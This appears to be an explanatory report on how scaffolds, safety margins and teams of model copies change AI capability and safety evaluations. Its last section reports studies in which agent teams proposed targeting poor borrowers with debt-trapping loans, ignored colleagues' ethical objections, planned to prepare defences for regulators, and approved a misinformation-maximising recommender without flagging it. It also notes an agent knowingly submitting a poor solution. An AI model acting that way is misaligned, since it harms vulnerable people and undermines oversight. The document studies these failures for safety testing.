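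The third reason, which matters most for current models, is that Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off to save money. A model that reasons before it acts may already do much of what a separate planner does, so a scaffold that supplies planning might add less when reasoning is on.

### One set of weights, two verdicts

The last two columns of the table are a cleaner comparison because those two scaffolds had identical tools. Suppose a developer's rule called for stronger safeguards once a model answered 80% of the harder questions correctly. GAIA's questions are harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same for a test of dangerous skills.

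Gemini 3.1 Pro made 258 attempts in each of two scaffolds, with the same weights, questions and tools. It answered 194 correctly (75.2%) in planner-actor-rater, which was below the threshold, and 222 (86.0%) in planner-then-executor, which was above it. A tester who had tried only the first scaffold would have reported in good faith that the model was below the threshold.

Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 86 distinct questions and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. But a developer deciding whether to add safeguards would have the same uncertainty, and usually only one of the two scores.

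The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by seven answers in planner-actor-rater but lost by ten in planner-then-executor. Rankings may still be fairly stable in general. A study by Ndzomga that Starace cites covered 33 scaffolds and found that the order of models held up even where predictions of their scores got worse. Stable rankings are useful for choosing a product but less useful for safety thresholds, which depend on the actual scores.

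If the threshold applies to the weights, the higher score is the relevant one, because the previous section defines capability as the best result within the budget. For the performance of a particular product, the relevant score is the one obtained in that product's own scaffold, even if it is lower.

### Time horizons and the scaffolds behind them

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to finish tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so this figure is not how long GPT-5 itself works.

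METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the usual procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. METR tries the model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes any spurious failures.
3. The agent attempts each task in a larger test set six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
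4. Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

METR chooses the scaffold at the second step and the inference budget at the third, so a time horizon describes an agent that METR has assembled. These choices have changed over the years. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR's earlier measurements ran most models in a scaffold called modular-public, which METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. The changes make old and new results a little harder to compare, although a fixed scaffold would also bias the comparison if it suited some models better than others.

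Time horizons are now much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a better scaffold doubled one model's time horizon, the gain would equal that from about 3.6 months of new models.

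Some readers suspected that METR was missing gains of that size because it mostly used its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the coding products that companies had spent years improving. To check, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and Triframe, a METR scaffold that is more elaborate than ReAct. Before each action in Triframe, one subagent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated action.

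The products did no better. METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as it lost. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A lack of tokens doesn't seem to explain this, since METR raised Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens per run and its time horizon barely changed.

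One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user. In one run, Opus in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

This may be consistent with Starace's 28 points because the two studies made different comparisons. METR had already found reasonable scaffolds for its models, so it was comparing one good arrangement with another. In its preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Starace's ReAct was an off-the-shelf baseline that nobody had adjusted for any of the models. The first well-matched scaffold may improve results a lot, and refining it further may improve them only a little. This is a guess that somebody should test directly, since the models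 and tasks also differed between the studies.

### Do safety scores depend on the scaffold?

A scaffold might also change how a model behaves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, whether a model refuses the right requests, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to think. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 answers after exclusions.

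The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second added a critic, which was the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased or false statements. The third was *map-reduce*, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat results within 2 points of each other as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

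The map-reduce result arose because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting step usually dropped the options. The separate calls answered an open question, and the final call then had to turn their answers into a choice among options those calls had never seen. In a related experiment, three workers each received the whole question and the scaffold combined their answers. The models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice questions both with and without this scaffold, so splitting up the work did no harm there when every worker saw the full question.

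The format of the questions affected safety scores more than most of the scaffolds did. Asking the same questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form raised the score by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 points for bias. Gringras extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers but used an AI judge for open-ended ones, so these gaps show how much a safety score can depend on the way it is measured, not that the models became safer.

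The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Overall, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but the 0.5% figure is a poor guide for a developer who plans to put Opus in a map-reduce scaffold.

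Scaffolds may still have a large effect on safety outside these benchmarks, which only test answers to questions. The ReAct agents had only a calculator, a notepad and a way to search the prompt, and they used a tool in about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had records. In the rest, the "agent" was a model answering a question. An agent with access to somebody's email has far more ways to cause harm, and these tests don't cover them. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, which act in physical settings. In that study, the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

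The scaffolds were also simple versions that Gringras built for the experiment, and each came with its own prompts, so the study can't separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from that of its wording. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work on the test software and was also one of the six models tested. The map-reduce finding holds without Opus, but Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software that a different model helped build.

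### Objections to testing the scaffolded system

Developers can write any number of scaffolds, and a popular one may change every week. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation of roughly 1,000 runs, so it couldn't evaluate every update. The results for a scaffolded system may therefore be out of date before they are published.

This is a strong objection to certifying each scaffold separately, but a weaker one to using several scaffolds to learn about a model. In Starace's table, ReAct was never the best scaffold for the harder questions, and a tester who tried the other two would have found every model's top score. Starace recommends running at least one alternative, which is enough to show whether a result is sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The alternative should be quite different from the first, since METR's comparison suggests a second well-tuned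 coding loop may add little. Testers can then save full retests for changes that matter, such as a new kind of tool or longer-lasting memory, and for models already close to a threshold.

A second objection is that the problem will disappear as models improve. A strong model can plan and check its own work, so it may need only a basic loop. The Fermat runs give this some support, since a newer model succeeded in November without the special platform that the August team used. The gap between the best and worst scaffold on Starace's easier questions also shrank, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

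But on the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the overall statistical test went against the prediction. One explanation is that an easy test leaves a strong model little room to improve, whatever its scaffold. If so, stronger models will need less help with today's tasks, but the scaffold will still matter for tasks at the edge of what they can do. Dangerous-capability thresholds tend to concern such tasks.

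The gap between best and worst scores is also slightly misleading here, because it combines the harm some scaffolds do with the help others give. Much of Haiku's gap on the easier questions arose because planner-then-executor cut its score from 46% to 23%, and a weak model can be sensitive to scaffolds because some of them confuse it. Opus's large gap on the harder questions came mostly from scaffolds that helped. A basic test will underestimate danger only when scaffolds improve a model's performance.

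The third objection is that attackers won't use the developer's scaffold, so a test of the product as sold says little about them.

A developer therefore needs at least two tests. One should use the product's real scaffold and permissions, to find out what customers will experience and whether the safeguards work. The other should use the best scaffold that skilled staff can build, with safeguards off. The second test doesn't have to copy a particular attacker, because its purpose is to estimate roughly the most that the model can do. The developer has some advantages, including knowledge of how it trained the model, but it also has a deadline, unlike an attacker who has stolen the weights. A criminal group could easily match the two to three engineer-weeks that Kwa and colleagues put into their most carefully tuned scaffolds, so a developer that puts less work than that into a dangerous-capability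 test is probably not trying hard enough.

### How large should a safety margin be?

Even a careful developer will miss some scaffolds, and people will invent others after the test. Developers usually compensate with a *safety margin*, which means acting before the measured score reaches a dangerous level. If danger begins at a score of *T*, and better elicitation might raise the score by as much as *g*, the developer should strengthen its safeguards at *T* − *g*.

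Starace's results show how much the alarm threshold depends on *g*. Suppose again that the danger level is 80%, and that a tester has only the ReAct scores. With a margin of 11 points, the difference between Gemini's scores in the two scaffolds with the same tools, the alarm would go off at 69%. With a margin of 28 points, Opus's largest gap, it would go off at 52%.

| Model | ReAct score | Best score in any of the three | Alarm at 69% | Alarm at 52% |
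|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | correctly silent | correctly silent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | correctly silent | false alarm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | missed | correct alarm |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | correct alarm, just | correct alarm |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | correct alarm | correct alarm |

The smaller margin misses Opus, which had the most to gain from a better scaffold. The larger one flags Opus but also Sonnet, whose best score was well below 80%. Flagging Sonnet may not be a false alarm, since a fourth scaffold might take it past 80%. For a capability that could help to kill many people, missing a dangerous model seems much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one, so the larger margin is the better choice. However, false alarms would delay useful products and might tempt developers to stop taking alarms seriously.

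A fixed number of percentage points is also a crude margin, because no scaffold can add 28 points to a score of 90%. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, may work better. Opus's rise from 56% to 84% multiplied its odds of success by about four, and the gain that Pimpale and colleagues found multiplied Sonnet 3.5's by a little over three. With a fourfold margin, testers would set the alarm at 50% for a danger level of 80%, and at about 83% for a danger level of 95%. For time horizons, the natural margin is a multiple of the length. If danger began at 40 hours and testers thought that better elicitation could double a model's time horizon, they would act at 20 hours.

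Comparing several scaffolds on the day of the test gives a minimum for *g*, because it includes only scaffolds that already exist. If scores are still rising when the tokens run out or the engineers stop tuning, the margin should be larger. The most useful evidence would come from retesting old models. A developer could run weights it tested a year ago on the same tasks in today's best scaffolds and see how much the scores have risen. Repeating this for several models would show how much *g* grows in a year. A developer that reviews its decision every six months could then use a smaller margin than one that releases its weights and can never take them back.

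If a test has no tasks that are clearly beyond a model, testers can't tell how far, if at all, the model is below the danger level. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit from the results. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

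Margins for error also work much better for capability than for behaviour. Finding another scaffold can only raise the best known score for a set of weights, so a tester knows to allow for a higher score. But a new scaffold can shift behaviour in either direction. The map-reduce scaffold that made Opus more sycophantic made Llama 4 less so, and subtracting a few points from each model's safety score would have been too lenient on Opus and too harsh on Llama 4. A developer that wants to know how its agent will behave has to test the configuration it plans to release.

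## What teams of copies can do that one instance cannot

A team of copies is another kind of scaffold, but it usually changes several things at once. The November Fermat team made more attempts than one instance could have in the same 28.7 hours, used more computation, finished sooner and shared its findings.

If a team of copies does better than one instance only because it makes more attempts, a tester can predict the team's results fairly well from separate runs of a single instance. But if the gain comes from copies building on each other's work, the tester has to run the team to measure it.

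### More attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A tester who made 20 tries would see only failures about two-thirds of the time, and might well conclude that the model can't do the task.

The calculation is wrong if 2% is an average over a whole benchmark. The model might be unable to solve half of the tasks and solve each of the others 4% of the time. It would still score 2% with one try per task, but with 100 tries per task it would solve only 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), or about 49%, of the tasks. The table includes a more extreme case.

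| Tries per task | Every task has a 2% success rate | Half have 4%, half are impossible | One in ten has 20%, the rest are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 10% |

One try per task isn't enough to tell these three models apart. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the simple formula, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ for an average success rate *s* and *n* tries, gives an upper bound on *coverage*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once. Coverage reaches the bound only if every task has the same success rate, because otherwise many of the extra tries go to tasks that the model has already solved or will never solve. A tester who wants to know what 1,000 copies could do therefore needs success rates for individual tasks, which take many tries to measure.

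Further training can move the one-try score and the coverage in opposite directions. A new model might beat an old one on single tries, while 256 copies of the old model could together solve tasks that 256 copies of the new one couldn't. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results for 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tries.

### Recognising a right answer

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one try is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. In 1,000 tries, the right answer will almost certainly appear about 300 times. But if the copies vote, the most common wrong answer will almost certainly win, so the team will do worse than a single copy, which is right 30% of the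 time.

Published results show the same gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 tries to 16 raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share of problems on which the system chose a correct answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. In the earlier *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage kept rising and eventually passed 95%, while voting and learned scoring methods stopped improving before 100 tries.

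An automatic checker solves this problem only if it is accurate enough. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 tries, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 100. In 100,000 tries, the checker will accept about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in eleven is right. More tries won't improve that ratio. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), earlier research on programming tasks found that such false positives limit what repeated tries can achieve, and that the best number of tries is often small.

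The Fermat agents could use Lean to check every proof, so repeated tries were unusually valuable to them. Dangerous tasks vary in how easily attempts can be checked. Someone looking for a way to break into a program can test each attempt on a private copy, while someone designing a new biological weapon may need slow and expensive laboratory work to tell good designs from bad ones. The same thousandfold increase in attempts is therefore probably more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, at least until biology has better automatic checks.

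### More computation

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a research system in which a lead agent handed out searches to subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal test. For example, the system found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step after another. The subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the lead on the larger Claude Opus 4, so this wasn't strictly a team of copies.

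The comparison was also unequal because the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* says such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

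A single agent couldn't necessarily use as many tokens as a team to the same effect, because its context is limited. A team can keep using tokens productively after one instance would have filled its context, which is an advantage even if the copies never exchange useful ideas.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, in which GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications, both as single agents and as teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. A team's lead could use up to five subagents at once. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed.

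| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team | Median time, one agent | Median time, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 min | 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 min | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 min | 174 min |

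The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant, and extra spending may account for nearly all of it. The medium-effort team scored 84.9% at a cost of $3.07, and a straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives about 83.5% at that cost. If returns to spending diminish, as they usually do, a single agent with that budget might have scored higher than 83.5%.

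Neither a team nor more effort significantly improved Opus's results, perhaps because they had little room left to improve. Most of the teams' extra cost came from re-reading, because the scaffold sends each subagent's context to the model again at every step. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Each arrangement ran only once, so small differences in the table may be chance.

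### Less elapsed time

A team can finish sooner than one instance even if it uses the same amount of computation. One instance would have needed over three years to work as many hours as the Fermat team did, and its model would have been long out of date by then. Speed can also determine whether an attack works, since criminals who learn of a new software flaw have to use it before people install the fix.

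A team saves less time when more of the work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a job is sequential, even 1,000 copies can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. The time saved also depends on the lead's plan. In Vals AI's tests, Sol's lead split up each application within the first few minutes so its subagents could work in parallel. Opus's lead usually began by writing a shared agreement about how the parts would fit together, then used builders and testers in successive waves. Opus's maximum-effort teams took more than twice as long as its single agents.

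A single obstacle can also hold up every agent in a team. Slides from UT Austin describe a project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux operating system. But at one stage every agent had the same task, to make Linux start, and adding agents didn't help until a change to the scaffold reshaped the problem.

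### Coordination on an equal budget

To test whether coordination itself helps, we have to compare the team with a system whose parts don't communicate, and give that system enough computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes that a win for the team is evidence for coordination only if the other system's computation budget was at least as large as the team's. Under the same rule, if the team doesn't win, that is evidence against coordination as long as the other system's budget was no larger.

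A team's token budget includes the messages its agents read. Suppose five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. They produce ten answers, and each agent reads four messages. If an answer is as long as the question, reading those 20 messages uses as many tokens as reading the question and answering it ten more times. A single agent should therefore get 20 tries for a fair comparison, but many published comparisons have given it only one.

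Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses experiments by Choi and colleagues covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark. One try averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, averaged 74.7%. The debate used more tokens than the vote and scored about three points lower.

Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single try and the study also reported a baseline with several tries. In 53 of them, the team did no better than that stronger baseline. However, many of these studies tested debate on questions with short answers, which is very different from having 1,000 agents prove parts of a theorem.

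In theory, debate should give disappointing results, because if every copy reads the same question and has no tools, their messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what is in the question and the weights. The copies can still benefit from thinking for longer, but so can a single copy. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a similar argument about questions that require linking several facts. They found that a single agent could match or beat a team when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly, which may happen when the context is very long.

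Agents with tools can learn things that weren't in the question, so they have more to tell each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six sets of tasks that involve using tools. They ran 260 configurations, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams the same limit on total steps. Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effects on particular tasks were very large.

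On financial analysis, a lead with subagents had a success rate of 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. One subagent could study regulatory filings while others looked at news and operations, and the lead combined their findings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. In the worst design, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Its success rate was 17%, compared with 57% for a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team with a lead had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and all the agents could already see the inventory.

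Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They compared teams and single agents on equal budgets, so this doesn't conflict with the gain by Sol's medium-effort team, which started from 77.6% but used two and a half times the budget. They also tested older models, in teams of at most four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew, because agents duplicated work, thought too much alike or spent too long coordinating.

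### Forty-five agents and a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger team that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team's 45 agents received the same prompt and shared a forum, and each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

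The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the team's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the team and the independent agents found flaws at comparable rates per token.

Coordination may still have helped. The agents built their own tools, learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and could concentrate on the code that looked most promising. But an agent working alone could also choose where to look. A better test of coordination would add 45 agents with the same freedom and budget but no forum.

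The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. It found the other 12, among a total of about 133 in the core code. If the two searches were independent, the model could have found about 133 × 21/12, or some 230, flaws in that code. The true number is higher if copies of one model tend to notice the same flaws, as they probably do. Neither method came close to finding all the flaws the model could find, and a tester who wanted a good estimate of that total would need to try both.

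The agents in this experiment didn't depend on each other much, because a flaw that one agent missed didn't harm another's work. Anthropic therefore also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The parts they built had to fit together, and the agents submitted each change to a shared code repository to be merged into the main version. Anthropic measured what fraction of changes the agents merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

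| Model | Merged most of its changes? | Shared much code? |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | no, especially in large teams | agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | yes | hardly any |
| Sonnet 5 | yes | a fair amount |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, worked on shared code and still merged most of its changes. Neither measure reflects the quality of the work, and every team's game was nearly unplayable. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. The choice of model seems to have affected coordination much more than the wording of the instructions did.

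The copies' similarity also caused trouble. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate lines of work. Thirty people would surely have produced more variety, and a team needs variety to explore many approaches.

Sometimes copies have to cooperate because each has information that the others lack. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups running on other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A team of copies therefore does better than a single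 instance only if the benefits of separate contexts outweigh the harm from information the copies fail to share.

### Why a safety test may want an unequal contest

An equal-budget comparison is the right way to find out whether coordination helps, but it can understate how dangerous a model is. A criminal group with $100,000 won't limit itself to what one instance could spend in an afternoon, so a safety test should spend the full $100,000 in whichever arrangement uses it best. The test should include any danger that comes from the extra computation, even though that computation would distort a comparison of designs.

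A team may not be the best arrangement. If the Minecraft tasks had been a test of dangerous planning, a tester who ran only the worst-performing kind of team would have reported a success rate of 17%, even though a single agent reached 57%. A safety test should include single agents with long reasoning, many separate attempts with a checker, and a coordinated team, all with the same generous budget.

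One use of the equal-budget results in safety work is to save money on testing. If a team does no better than separate attempts at the same cost, testers can estimate what 1,000 copies would do from the success rates of single instances, using the arithmetic of repeated attempts. They can then run full team tests only on tasks where coordination is known to help, such as searches that divide into parts.

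They also help a developer choose safeguards. Suppose customers could do something dangerous only by making thousands of separate attempts. A cap on how many instances a customer may run at once would slow them down but not stop them, because they could make the attempts one after another. A cap on total spending would limit how many attempts they could make. If the danger came from copies sharing findings, the developer could watch the messages and shared files, where the important steps would be visible. If the attack had a deadline, elapsed time would matter most, and the cap on simultaneous instances might be enough.

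### Models trained to direct subagents

In Anthropic's 2025 research system, people wrote much of the coordination into prompts, including rules about how many subagents to start. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon train models to make such decisions themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot did so with its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which, according to Kimi, can direct up to 100 subagents without anyone defining their roles in advance. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a limit of 300 for K2.5's successor, K2.6.

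*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, explains the training. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Only the orchestrator learned. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal whether the orchestrator planned badly or a subagent made a mistake. The orchestrator's reward was:

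**r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf**

- *r_perf* is the reward for doing the task well.
- *r_parallel* is a bonus for starting subagents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself.
- *r_finish* is a bonus for subagents completing their assigned work. It discourages the orchestrator from collecting the other bonus by starting lots of pointless subagents.
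- *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the size of the two bonuses, and both shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts.

Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 53 steps but only 31 are critical. Splitting the longest job into three parts of 10 steps would leave the total unchanged and cut the critical steps to 13. The limit encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, and rewards saving time rather than computation. On a test of gathering large amounts of information from the web, the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

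K2.5 also scored higher on BrowseComp as a team, with 78.4% compared with 60.6% as a single agent. But a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up got 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the team's 17.8. Much of what the team contributed was probably extra context space. On Moonshot's own benchmark of tasks chosen to suit teams, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but there was no comparison with a single agent that discarded old material.

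Part of the orchestration is in Kimi K2.5's weights. The scaffold still starts the subagents and carries their messages, but the model decides when to start them, how many to use and what each should do. *SwarmBench* (2026) therefore tests orchestration as an ability of the model. Anyone who downloads or steals such weights gets a model already trained to direct subagents as well as do their work, and needs much less skill to build a capable team.

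This also lets testers measure how much of a team's ability comes from the orchestrator's weights, by changing only the model in charge and keeping the scaffold, subagents and budget the same. For a model trained this way, a test that provides no command for starting subagents leaves out a skill the developer deliberately taught it, so the test is a poor measure of what the model can do.

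## Whether good behaviour carries over from one instance to a team

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they mostly check the results by testing one instance at a time. They can infer how a team will behave from these tests only if good behaviour *composes*. A property composes if a team has it whenever every member has it. For example, if no member can reach the internet, a team with no other tools can't either. But spending less than $100 doesn't compose, because ten members could spend $90 each.

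The vote on the laboratory procedure showed that a team can do something every member would refuse to do. Dividing up a task can have the same effect without a vote. Suppose a bank asks a team of agents to make its loans more profitable. One agent works out which customers bring in the most money, and another lists the areas where they live. A third designs a loan that is easy to extend, and a fourth writes a friendly letter offering it. Banks do all of these things legitimately. But if the most profitable customers are poor people who don't understand the loans and pay a lot in late fees, the four agents have designed a scheme for keeping them in debt, and the agent that writes the letter may see nothing to object to.

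Standards that allow some errors raise a different problem, because every member of a team can meet such a standard while the team as a whole misses it. Suppose eight coders each build a filter for a hospital, and a patient gets treatment only after passing all eight. Each filter meets a target of passing 95% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the filters err independently, the whole system treats only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of those patients.

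### Consultants and coders

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams and single instances of the same model a lending task much like this one. It was one of 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

In ten of the tasks, a simulated client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. Each scenario came from a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In the case behind the lending task, Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the proposal.

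In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders who approved each other's work. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating fewer patients saves money but misses more cases. The other was to build a news recommender from data in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones.

Shen and colleagues scored the programs by running them on new data and counting the sepsis cases they missed or the false stories they recommended. An AI judge scored the proposals for business merit and ethics. The 1-to-7 ethics scale came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so it measured how well the proposals kept to the developer's own stated standards. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and told it to simulate a discussion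 among them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, where their proposals scored 2.92 points lower. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned full marks, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. The judge might also have been rewarding cautious language, so people rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

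The lending task had one of the largest gaps between the single agent and the team. Shen and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one run, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. A team proposed concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and putting customers on 18-month refinancing cycles. Some of its members raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by proposing to prepare documents defending the plan to regulators.

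The transcripts suggest several causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did those jobs without considering the purpose of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the proposal heard mostly from those willing to go ahead. Agents also tended to go along with each other's requests, adding a caveat to a bad plan instead of rejecting it.

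Peer review didn't prevent this. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another coder to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

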